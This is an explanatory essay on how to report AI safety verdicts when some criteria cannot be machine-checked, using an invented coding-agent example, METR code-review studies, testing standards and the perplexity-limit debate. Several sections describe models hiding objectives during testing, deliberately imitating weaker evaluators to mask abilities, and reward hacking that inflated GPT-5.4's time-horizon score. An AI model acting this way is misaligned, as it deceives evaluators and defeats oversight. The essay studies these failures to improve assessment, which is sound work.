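# Reporting safety verdicts when only some criteria can be machine-checked

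## What is a safety verdict, and why can a machine check only part of it?

A safety verdict is an assessor's overall conclusion about whether a system is safe enough for a particular use. Certifiers issue such verdicts on aircraft software, and evaluators now issue them on AI models before release. An assessor usually starts by breaking "safe enough" into criteria, or conditions for the system to meet, and then collects evidence on each, such as a test log, a proof, a reviewer's notes, or a letter from the developer. If every criterion is required, a single failure rules out a verdict of "safe". The harder case is when nothing has failed but the evidence varies widely in quality, because a word like "passed" then covers both what the assessor knows and what the assessor has merely been told.

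A criterion can be machine-checked, judged, attested or unassessed. It is machine-checked when a program determines whether it is met and anyone with access can rerun that program. Tests, proof checkers and static analysers (programs that examine code without running it) are examples. A criterion is judged when a person or a model decides whether it is met, and someone can estimate how often such decisions are wrong. It is attested when an interested party, usually the developer, asserts that it is met and nobody independent has checked. Otherwise, it is unassessed.

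A criterion is not machine-checked just because a computer applies it. A language model that grades another model's answers is acting as a judge, and rerunning it may only repeat its mistakes. A test can also be badly written, but anyone can read it and see what counts as a pass.

### A coding agent and ten criteria

Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, change the company's live systems. The company requires the agent to meet ten criteria and tests it on a copy of those systems. The case is invented, but the criteria are all of familiar kinds.

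| Criterion | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests: every trial change passes the company's automated tests | Machine-checked | Pass |
| Secrets: a static analyser finds no passwords or keys in the agent's code | Machine-checked | Pass |
| Permissions: the agent's account cannot delete backups or widen its own access | Machine-checked | Pass |
| Rollback: a script undoes each trial change within five minutes | Machine-checked | Pass |
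| Logging: the log holds every command that the agent ran in the trial | Machine-checked | Pass |
| Approval gate: no change goes live without a recorded human approval (a proof checker accepts a proof about the gate's code) | Machine-checked | Pass |
| Harmless changes: reviewers read 200 randomly chosen trial changes and look for harm that the tests miss | Judged | Pass |
| Accurate explanations: reviewers compare the agent's account of each of those changes with what the change does | Judged | Pass |
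| Clean training: the developer did not train the agent on the company's tests | Attested | Developer asserts it |
| No concealed objective: the agent has no aim that it hides during testing | Unassessed | None |

Better testing tools alone would not make the criteria in the last four rows machine-checkable, and the obstacle differs from row to row. Some of the six machine-checked passes also show less than they appear to, for a reason computer scientists worked out while studying programs that run indefinitely.

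### What a finite observation can settle

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* begins with a finite stretch that no continuation can turn into a run in *P*. The approval gate is an example because the first unapproved change breaks the criterion at an identifiable moment, and nothing later can repair it.

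A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α can be continued by some β so that the whole run αβ is in *P*. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is guaranteed service, meaning that every request eventually gets an answer. A finite record can neither refute nor confirm this, because a request that has waited a year may be answered tomorrow, and a system that has answered every request so far may never answer the next one.

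(The word "safety" is narrower here than in "safety verdict". A system that is safe in the everyday sense often needs properties of both kinds, for instance an emergency stop that eventually stops the machine.)

A monitor is a program that follows a running system and outputs a result as it goes. It sees only a finite opening stretch of the run, so a property's definition determines which results the monitor can reach. For a safety property, it can output "violated" or "inconclusive" but never "satisfied", because only an infinite run satisfies such a property, as *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) explains. A finite stretch can confirm a guarantee property, which requires some good thing to happen at least once, according to *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), but it cannot refute one. For some liveness properties, a monitor can neither confirm nor refute the property. The standard example,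 used in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015), is the requirement that an event *a* occur infinitely often.

A careful report would therefore describe a clean test record on a safety property as "no violation so far". Adding a deadline to a requirement that something eventually happens makes violations testable, because a test can detect a missed deadline. This is why the rollback criterion specifies five minutes. Knowing how the system is built helps more. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, describes a system known to produce exactly one special event, either an error or a harmless signal, and nothing unusual afterwards. A monitor that detects the harmless signal can output "true" for the claim that no error ever occurs, even after only a few steps. The proof about the approval gate also relies on knowing how the system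 is built, and it covers every run that the gate's code allows, including runs that nobody observed.

Many criteria combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property *P* is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety half is the smallest safety property that contains *P*, and the liveness half contains every run except those that are in the safety half but not in *P*. Program correctness, for example, splits into "if it stops, the answer is right" and "it stops". An assessor can report on each half separately, which is often more informative than a single "inconclusive" for the whole.

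### Missing specifications, hidden properties and confidential records

The two judged criteria are hard to machine-check for a simpler reason, which is that nobody has defined "harmful change" or "accurate explanation" in terms a program could apply. Laws contain such criteria too. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that it sets no threshold for correctness and names no method of verification. A developer could satisfy a permissive reading by showing the overseer a map of the inputs that most influenced the output, whether or not the map reflects how the model reached its answer. The company with the coding agent could write its own specification, for example that no change may raise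 the rate of failed transactions by more than one per cent, and have a program check it. But the program would be checking a substitute for "harmless", and somebody would still have to judge whether the substitute is close enough.

The concealed-objective criterion is the hardest of the ten because it requires that something hidden be absent. Bollig gives a minimal example. A system shows the same symbol at every step, even in runs where an error occurs. An observer therefore can't distinguish runs with the error from runs without it, however long they watch.

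An AI model adds a complication because the evaluator watches outputs that the model itself produces. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, represents the evaluator and the model by the distinctions each can draw among inputs. If the evaluator can tell two inputs apart and the model cannot, the model must answer both in the same way, and an evaluator who tries both will notice. If the model draws finer distinctions than the evaluator, it can ignore the extra distinctions and answer as though it could not draw them. Passing a test therefore establishes a minimum for what the model can distinguish, but no maximum. Pressing the model harder does not change this. Only an evaluator who draws finer distinctions can raise the minimum, and even that fails if the model exactly imitates a weaker one.

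In the example, an agent could recognise a security hole that its reviewers cannot see, leave it in place, and look exactly like an agent that had missed it. Mahran's theorems concern the ability to tell inputs apart, which a task requires but which does not guarantee success at it. They also assume that the model knows how the evaluator perceives things and can compute the right imitation, and a real model may make mistakes. Even so, the burden of proof is on whoever claims that an ability is missing. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If it infers from behaviour alone that an ability is missing, it must include the explicit assumption that the model cooperated.

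Objectives raise the same problem as abilities. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that when a model can react to signs that it is being tested, its compliance on a finite set of tests does not identify its objectives. Tests are still useful for finding violations, but "the agent recognised the trial as a trial" remains a defeater for the company's verdict, meaning a specific doubt that would undermine the verdict if true.

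The attested row exists because the developer's training records are confidential. The developer may well have run a program over them to look for the company's tests, but nobody outside can rerun it, so the company has only the developer's word for the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, and it grades audits partly by how far the auditor has to rely on the audited company's own statements.

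### The argument that laws presume more than verifiers can check

In a May 2026 position paper, Seth and Sankarapu extend the problem of hidden properties to law. They argue that AI rules now presume evidence about matters such as hidden objectives and loss of control, but behavioural tests, the usual source of evidence, cannot provide it. They call the result fragile assurance. By their definition, a safety claim, even a true one, is fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence does not support the inference to the claim.

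To show the mismatch, Seth and Sankarapu compare two levels of access for each of 21 laws, codes and voluntary frameworks. The scale has five steps: querying the model, reading documentation, seeing some of the model's internals, seeing all of its weights and training data, and inspecting it with the authority of the state. For each instrument *i*, *A*ᵢ is the level implied by the accepted evidence. *V*ᵢ is the highest level that outside evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit METR, routinely obtained under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. The distance from *V*ᵢ up to *A*ᵢ is the "audit gap". They code an instrument green if there is no gap, amber if special access arrangements could close it, and red if closing it would take access that nobody currently deploys at scale.

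Three of the 21 are red, sixteen are amber, and one, a United Nations resolution, has no colour. The remaining entry, Singapore's AI Verify, is a testing toolkit with a questionnaire. It is partly green because most of its claims are about things a test can decide, such as robustness to specified inputs and measured bias. Seth and Sankarapu do not object to using behavioural tests for claims of that kind, or to show that a capability is present.

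For hidden properties, they want evidence from inside the model. In their proposed pilot, an outside verifier would reproduce three measurements and check them against thresholds fixed in advance: a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity), an experiment that alters parts of that activity to see the effect, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. They cite work in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging one per cent of honest ones. Those researchers had access to the model's internals, which verifiers do not have under current law.

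The legal half of this argument is weaker than the technical half. California's SB 53, one of the three red entries, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, does not mention hidden objectives. The law does count a model's evasion of its developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, so a serious assessment would have to consider hidden objectives. But the public duty is to report on the assessment, and a developer could apparently comply by reporting that it had been unable to rule hidden objectives out. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires evaluation, adversarial testing and the mitigation of systemic risks, but it does not name hidden objectives either.

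The coding also has problems. Seth and Sankarapu colour SB 53 red and Article 55 amber, although they presume the same access for both, queries plus documentation. The red seems to come from their reading of California's catastrophic-risk language. They also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but the statute provides for up to $1 million per violation, and SB 53 is one of only four entries they checked against the primary legal text. These problems don't affect the narrower point that matters for a verdict, which is that if "no concealed objective" is a criterion, passing behavioural tests does not establish it.

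Seth and Sankarapu name three findings that would change their view if they emerged within two or three years, and the three are not equally strong. The first is that behavioural evaluators routinely catch hidden-objective failures before release, which would answer their argument directly. The natural way to show this is to plant objectives in models without telling the evaluators and count how many they miss, although someone would then have to argue that objectives that arise by accident are no harder to find than planted ones. The second is that pilots show internal measurements distinguish aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones no better than good behavioural tests do. This would count against the proposed remedy but leave the gap where it was. The third is that oversight bodies accept records of a sound process as sufficient for the claims now coded red. This would settle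 what the law requires without establishing what the model is like.

Another reply is that control protocols could make the criterion unnecessary, because they restrict what a system can do whatever its objectives are. The approval gate in the example is a small control protocol. If the company could show that its human approvers would stop every harmful change, it might strike "no concealed objective" from the list. Seth and Sankarapu answer that control limits risk only while the protocol holds. In the example, that means while the approvers notice what they are approving, so the company would have replaced an unassessed criterion with a judged one. That may well be an improvement, since the company can measure the approvers' error rate.

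### Three ways to report the example

The company's assessor now has six machine-checked passes, two judged passes, one assertion and one blank, and must word a conclusion.

A verdict cap limits how favourable the verdict may be while specified evidence is missing. With a cap, the report would rate the agent no higher than "acceptable for supervised use" until someone has assessed the concealed-objective criterion. An interval gives a range, here with worst-case bounds that count every unknown first as bad and then as good. With an interval, the report would state that between eight and ten of the ten required criteria hold, provided that the machine checks and the reviewers were right. A list of residual claims sets out what the verdict needs but the assessment did not establish. With this list, the report would give the eight passes and add that the verdict also depends on the developer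 not having trained the agent on the company's tests and on the agent having no concealed objective.

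## Does passing the checkable criteria predict the rest?

Passing six machine checks is evidence that an unchecked criterion holds only if systems that meet that criterion pass more often than systems that don't. A pass multiplies the odds that the criterion holds by the ratio of the first pass rate to the second. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Software is a good place to study this because programmers score code with tests and also have colleagues read it.

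### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) applies both automated tests and human review to the same AI-written code. METR chose 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the developers' tests. It passed all of a task's tests in 38 per cent of attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could accept it into its main code without substantial further work. None of the 15 met that standard, including the four that had passed every test.

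| Defect | In the 11 changes that failed the tests | In the 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing made a large difference to the first row, which is what the tests measure, and little or none to the others. With only four passing changes, a single change moves a percentage by 25 points, so the small differences in the other rows are not meaningful. METR did guess that the four passing changes would need less repair work, at 26 minutes each against 42 for all 15. Both projects have stricter standards than most software, and the reviewers were not their maintainers.

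METR's second study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used real maintainers and many more changes. It concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects on which a program scores each fix by running tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without being told who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted scores 50. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the program.

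Many rejections were about style, which matters little for safety, but others were for changes that broke other code or did not fix the problem, which matters much more. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise, and METR does not claim that the gap is a fundamental limit. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the figures may understate how well current models do. But a current model's pass on this benchmark may also be weaker evidence, because the model may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated in this way.

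Failing the tests was more informative than passing them. METR had maintainers look at some changes that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem on which the tests had rejected a valid fix. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests that these tests were much better at rejecting bad changes than at certifying good ones. That is partly because people had already screened the benchmark for unfair tests. Elsewhere, a failure can mislead too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests that come with a particular change are sometimes too strict, because they were written to validate that change and not every correct solution.

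### Passing without doing the task

A program can also record a success when the system has not done the task at all. METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The first scoring of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave a horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring to get credit without doing the work. Discounting those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how such attempts were treated, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports.

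The corrected figure depends partly on human judgment, even though METR deliberately uses tasks that a program can score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide which ones to score again. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the estimate depends on those decisions.

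Which of the two GPT-5.4 figures is conservative depends on the claim. The 13-hour figure overstates the risk if the claim is that the model cannot carry out long tasks by itself, but understates it if the claim is that the model can be trusted to finish them properly. For the company with the coding agent, part of a high score may also be evidence against the agent meeting the unchecked criteria, because an agent that cheats on tests gives its assessor reason to doubt its conduct elsewhere.

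### How selection and rewards weaken the link

Even a fair test predicts less well when developers use it to decide what to submit. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate agents make only harmless changes. The harmless agents pass the company's tests 95 per cent of the time and the harmful ones 10 per cent. After one round, 19 harmless agents and 8 harmful ones have passed, so an agent that passes has a 70 per cent chance of being harmless, up from 20 per cent before testing.

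Suppose developers can adjust any agent that fails and submit it again, up to ten attempts in all. Suppose also that each attempt gives a harmful agent an independent 10 per cent chance of passing and leaves it as harmful as before. About 65 per cent of the harmful agents (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or 52, will pass at some point, as will almost all of the 20 harmless ones. An agent that passes now has only a 28 per cent chance of being harmless. The tests are the same and nobody has cheated, but the repeated attempts have made a pass weaker evidence of harmlessness, so an assessor cannot interpret a pass without knowing how many attempts were made.

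Rewards have a similar effect, because they change what developers work on. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model a worker who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Take a team that spends *t*₁ hours a week on passing tests and *t*₂ hours on making the agent's explanations accurate. Its payoff is

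(6 + *s*)*t*₁ + 6*t*₂ − ½*t*₁² − ½*t*₂² − ½*t*₁*t*₂

The 6 is what the team gets from an hour's work on either task without a bonus, such as professional satisfaction, and *s* is a bonus for each hour's worth of progress on the tests. The squared terms make each further hour on a task more tiring, and the last term makes work on one task more tiring when the team also works on the other. The team does best when more time on either task would bring no net gain, which gives two equations: *t*₁ + ½*t*₂ = 6 + *s* and *t*₂ + ½*t*₁ = 6.

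| Bonus *s* | Hours on tests | Hours on explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 |

Total effort rises from 8 hours to 12 and the test results improve throughout, but effort on the neglected task falls to nothing. Because a safety verdict requires every criterion to hold, that task determines the outcome. The full model adds noisy measurements and a worker who dislikes risk. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when tasks compete for a worker's effort and one cannot be measured, an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus for the measurable task.

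The result reverses if the tasks help each other. With a plus sign on the last term, the team spends 12 hours on each task without a bonus, and a bonus of 3 raises the hours to 16 and 14. The evidence is mixed on which case AI development resembles. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, often uses rewards that a program can calculate. METR warned in 2025 that pushing such scores upward might increase reward hacking without a matching gain in useful work. But METR also found that the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, which the benchmark's tests do not score. Across all five models, acceptance by maintainers rose more slowly than test scores, but METR considers that trend weak evidence because it depends on which models are included.

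### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026 a proposal from OpenAI raised the same problem for the whole industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is

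*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. No judge is involved, although only someone with access to the model can run the calculation. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits of this general kind, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported.

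Perplexity predicts capability to a considerable extent. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on a broad capability index to two variables, perplexity before further training and release date. The fit accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. But among models of equal perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the leading closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov does not assume, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

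Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. The report also gives the other two drawbacks. A developer could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and a limit on pretraining alone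 would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. Holmström and Milgrom describe the same shift of effort, but caused by a bonus instead of a restriction.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data and decide what counts as gaming, so the machine-checked criterion would depend on a judged one. Larsen et al. still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits. They expect auditors to notice the worst abuses and developers to improve the standard over time.

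Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit, but weaker against what Pachocki proposed. Pachocki included other measurements and acknowledged that perplexity does not capture advances outside pretraining. Kaplan also wants to track loss, alongside capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The exchange does show that high perplexity is not enough to clear a model. Predicting unseen text well is hard, so low perplexity is good evidence that a model is capable. But high perplexity is poor evidence that a model is weak, especially once developers have a reason to want it high, whereas they had every reason to want it low in the period Ivanov's data cover.

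### When the inference is reasonable

The inference from checked to unchecked criteria is soundest when someone has measured how often it holds. An assessor can take a random sample of systems or outputs that passed, have people judge them on the unchecked criterion, and report how many met it. The sample must resemble the case being assessed. In METR's merge study, the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was 18 points for one project and 43 for another, so a rate from one company's code may not hold for another's. The sample must also have gone through the same selection, with similar training and a similar number of attempts.

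Without such a measurement, an assessor needs a reason to think that both criteria depend on the same thing and that it would be difficult to pass the checkable one without meeting the other. Keeping the tests secret helps make that difficult, but it gives no reason to think the criteria depend on the same thing. The agent in METR's 2025 study never saw the tests, and its documentation was still poor.

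In the coding-agent example, passing the automated tests bears differently on each of the four remaining criteria. It gives some support to "harmless changes", since a change that breaks the system is one kind of harmful change, and the company can use the reviewers' sample of 200 to estimate how much support. It is weak evidence of accurate explanations, because correct code can come with a false description. It counts slightly against clean training, because an agent trained on the company's tests would pass them more often than one that had never seen them. It does not show whether the agent has a concealed objective, because an agent that hides an aim during testing could pass as often as an honest one.

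## How should an unknown result count in the overall verdict?

The assessor of the coding agent has eight passes, one assertion and one blank, and the company requires all ten criteria. Ordinary logic cannot combine these results because it allows only "true" and "false". In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene added a third value, for calculations that may never finish. With "pass", "fail" and "unknown" as the three values, his "strong" table for "and" looks like this:

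| and | Pass | Unknown | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | Pass | Unknown | Fail |
| **Unknown** | Unknown | Unknown | Fail |
| **Fail** | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Each cell can be worked out by replacing the unknowns with every possible combination of passes and fails. If the combined result is always the same, that result goes in the cell. Otherwise the cell is "unknown". One failure therefore makes the verdict a fail, and if there are no failures, a single unknown makes it unknown. Kleene also described a weak table, in which any unknown makes the whole result unknown, even when another criterion has failed. That would suit a safety verdict badly, because a company that knows its agent can delete the backups already knows that the agent fails.

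For the coding agent, the strong table gives "unknown". An assessor who trusts the developer will count the assertion about clean training as a pass, and one who doesn't will count it as unknown. The verdict is the same either way because the concealed-objective criterion is still unknown. If the rollback script had taken six minutes instead of five, the verdict would be "fail", and nobody would need to investigate the other two criteria to reach it.

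The table treats a judged pass as certain, although the reviewers may have missed something. It also ignores what the criteria mean. Suppose the company added a criterion that the log contain no personal data, but some of the agent's commands contain it. The agent could not meet both this criterion and the existing one that the log hold every command. If nobody had assessed either, the table would give "unknown", although the correct verdict would be "fail".

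A bigger difficulty is that every agent that doesn't fail could be rated "unknown". Behavioural tests cannot establish that an agent has no concealed objective, so an agent with nine solid passes gets the same verdict as one that nobody has examined. Assessors therefore have a reason to look for a rule that credits completed work. Several existing standards contain such rules, some of which also credit work that nobody has done.

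### Result labels in testing standards

Telecommunications engineers routinely combine partial results. They write many of their tests in TTCN-3, a language maintained by the European standards body ETSI. A TTCN-3 test can run several components at the same time, such as one for each end of a phone call. Each component has its own verdict, which starts as "none". The test's author can set it to "pass", "inconclusive" or "fail". When a component finishes, the test system merges its verdict into the verdict for the whole test.

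Under the rules in ETSI's *ES 201 873-1 V4.13.1* (2021), a verdict can only get worse once a component has set it. An "inconclusive" replaces a "pass", and a "fail" replaces either. For these three values, the rules match Kleene's strong table. The system can also issue an "error" verdict when the test breaks down, and no other verdict can replace it.

"None" works differently, because any other verdict replaces it, including "pass". A component that never sets a verdict therefore doesn't affect the overall verdict. If the coding agent's assessor ran a component for each criterion, and the last two never set a verdict, the overall verdict would be "pass". If those two set "inconclusive" on the same evidence, the overall verdict would be "inconclusive".

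A test's author can guard against this. One of ETSI's sample programs records a "fail" if a component is shut down before it has set a verdict. If the component had already set one, the program records "inconclusive", with a comment that the case needs further analysis.

Web accessibility testing has a similar problem, because a program can check whether an image has a text description but often can't check whether the description is any good. The *Evaluation and Report Language (EARL) 1.0 Schema*, from the web standards consortium W3C, provides five outcomes: passed, failed, cannot tell, inapplicable and untested. "Untested" means nobody has carried out the test. "Cannot tell" means somebody has but it is still unclear whether the subject passed, usually because an automated test needs human judgment to reach a decision.

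The distinction is useful for the concealed-objective criterion, which is "untested" in the example. Suppose the company ran a hundred scenarios designed to tempt the agent into revealing a hidden aim, and the agent revealed none. The outcome should then change to "cannot tell", not "passed", because the agent could still be hiding one. Kleene's table treats "untested" and "cannot tell" alike, but they require different next steps. The company may need only time and money to resolve an untested criterion, but it needs a different method if testing has left the question open.

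EARL also records who made each assertion and whether they tested automatically, manually, semi-automatically, or by an undisclosed or unknown process. An assessor could use these fields to mark the clean-training criterion as "passed", with the developer as the source and the process as undisclosed. Readers could then decide how much to trust that result. However, the schema has no rule for combining outcomes into a verdict. W3C published it as a note rather than a full standard when the working group's charter ended, because too few products had implemented it.

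### Scores that leave out unchecked rules

XCCDF, a format for security checklists, does have rules for combining results. A typical checklist rule might require passwords of at least twelve characters, and a program checks whether a computer complies. NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*, from the US standards institute, separates several ways of not getting an answer. "Error" means that the program could not complete the check, perhaps because it lacked permission to read a file. "Unknown" means that some other problem occurred, for example that the testing tool could not interpret the output. "Notchecked" means that the program never evaluated the rule, usually because the rule came with no check or with one that the program does not support. (Program verifiers also return "unknown", often because they have run out of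 time.)

When XCCDF combines results with "and", a pass and an "unknown" give "unknown", as in Kleene's table, but a pass and a "notchecked" give a pass.

In the "flat" model, a system's score is the total weight of the rules it passed, and the maximum is the total weight of the rules that count. Rules marked "unknown" or "error" count towards the maximum, so they lower the score relative to it, but rules marked "notchecked" do not count at all. The "absolute" model gives 1 if the flat score equals its maximum and 0 otherwise.

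The label that the assessor chooses for the last two criteria of the coding agent therefore decides the result, if all ten have equal weight:

| Rule for combining | Last two left blank ("none" or "notchecked") | Last two marked "inconclusive" or "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| TTCN-3 verdict | Pass | Inconclusive |
| XCCDF "and" table | Pass | Unknown |
| XCCDF flat score | 8 out of 8 (100%) | 8 out of 10 (80%) |
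| XCCDF absolute score | 1 | 0 |

Leaving a rule out of the denominator amounts to a guess about how it would have turned out. If a system passes *p* of the *n* rules that somebody checked, and *k* more went unchecked, then

*p*/*n* = (*p* + *k* × *p*/*n*) / (*n* + *k*)

The right-hand side is the score over all the rules if the unchecked ones pass at the same rate as the checked ones. That may be a fair estimate if the checked rules were chosen at random. But assessors usually leave a rule unchecked because it is hard to check, and METR's reviews of AI-written code give little reason to expect hard-to-check rules to pass at the same rate as easy ones.

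The scoring rule can also give a system a higher score when the checker is weaker. If a system meets six rules out of ten and breaks four, it scores 60 per cent with a complete checker. It scores six out of eight, or 75 per cent, with a checker that cannot test two of the broken rules, and 100 per cent with one that cannot test any of the four. If no rule is checked at all, the flat score and its maximum are both zero, and because they are equal, the absolute model as written gives a perfect score of 1.

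Dropping a rule from the score is correct when the rule does not apply, such as when it concerns a feature the computer doesn't have. XCCDF's scoring wrongly treats "notchecked" the same as "notapplicable". NIST does warn that flat scores for different systems may not be directly comparable, because the maximum varies. The full results must also contain an entry for every selected rule, so a reader can identify the unchecked rules from those results, but not from the percentage alone.

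XCCDF has a better way to handle cases where a person disagrees with a program's result. An auditor may change the result, but the entry must keep the old result next to the new one, with the reason, the time and the name of the person responsible. In NIST's example, a program reported a failure because a setting was stricter than the check had allowed for, and an inspector changed the result to a pass. Readers of the record can see that the criterion was first machine-checked and then judged by a person.

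### Averages that let strengths offset gaps

With a weighted average, one unknown result doesn't make the whole verdict unknown, but a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another. If the assessor weights the ten criteria equally and counts an unknown as zero, the coding agent scores 80 per cent. An agent that could delete the company's backups but met the other nine criteria would score 90 per cent. The agent with a known and serious fault would therefore score higher than the one with two unknown results.

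Adjusting the weights cannot make every criterion necessary for a pass unless the pass mark is very high. Suppose each criterion is either met or not, and the weights add up to 100 per cent. With ten criteria, at least one has a weight of 10 per cent or less, so a system can fail that one and still score at least 90 per cent. Only a pass mark above 90 per cent can make all ten necessary. With 65 criteria, the pass mark would have to be above about 98.5 per cent, and it would be simpler to require every criterion directly.

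*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria to rate twelve AI companies' policies on managing catastrophic risks. The rating comes from the organisation SaferAI. It scores each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent and groups the criteria into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

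Ranking the companies by their weakest dimension, which is closer in spirit to a conjunction, changes the order:

| Company | Overall score | Lowest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% (analysis) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% (analysis) |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% (identification) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% (identification) |
| xAI | 16% | 5% (treatment) |
| Magic | 11% | 8% (treatment) |

Anthropic leads on the average mainly because it scored 49 per cent on governance against OpenAI's 35, but OpenAI's lowest dimension score is higher than Anthropic's. Amazon and Microsoft have the same average but different minimums, and Magic moves ahead of xAI when companies are ranked by their minimum. The minimum still hides low scores on individual criteria, because each dimension score is an average. For example, all twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on a commitment to look for risks outside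 the known categories.

If a company had to meet all 65 criteria to pass, every company would fail, and the result would show nothing about the differences between them. Stelling and colleagues want to identify gaps, compare companies and track their progress, and an average suits those purposes. They do not claim that any score makes a company safe. The average would become a problem if a regulator or customer took a score of 34 per cent, or even 90, as permission to go ahead.

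The rating gives a criterion zero if the company's policy does not mention it. The raters read only the policies, not research papers or the reports that companies publish with their models. A practice that a company follows but does not disclose therefore counts the same as one it does not follow, much as some ratings treat an unanswered survey question as a "no". XCCDF's "notchecked" result has the opposite problem, because it removes the question from the score.

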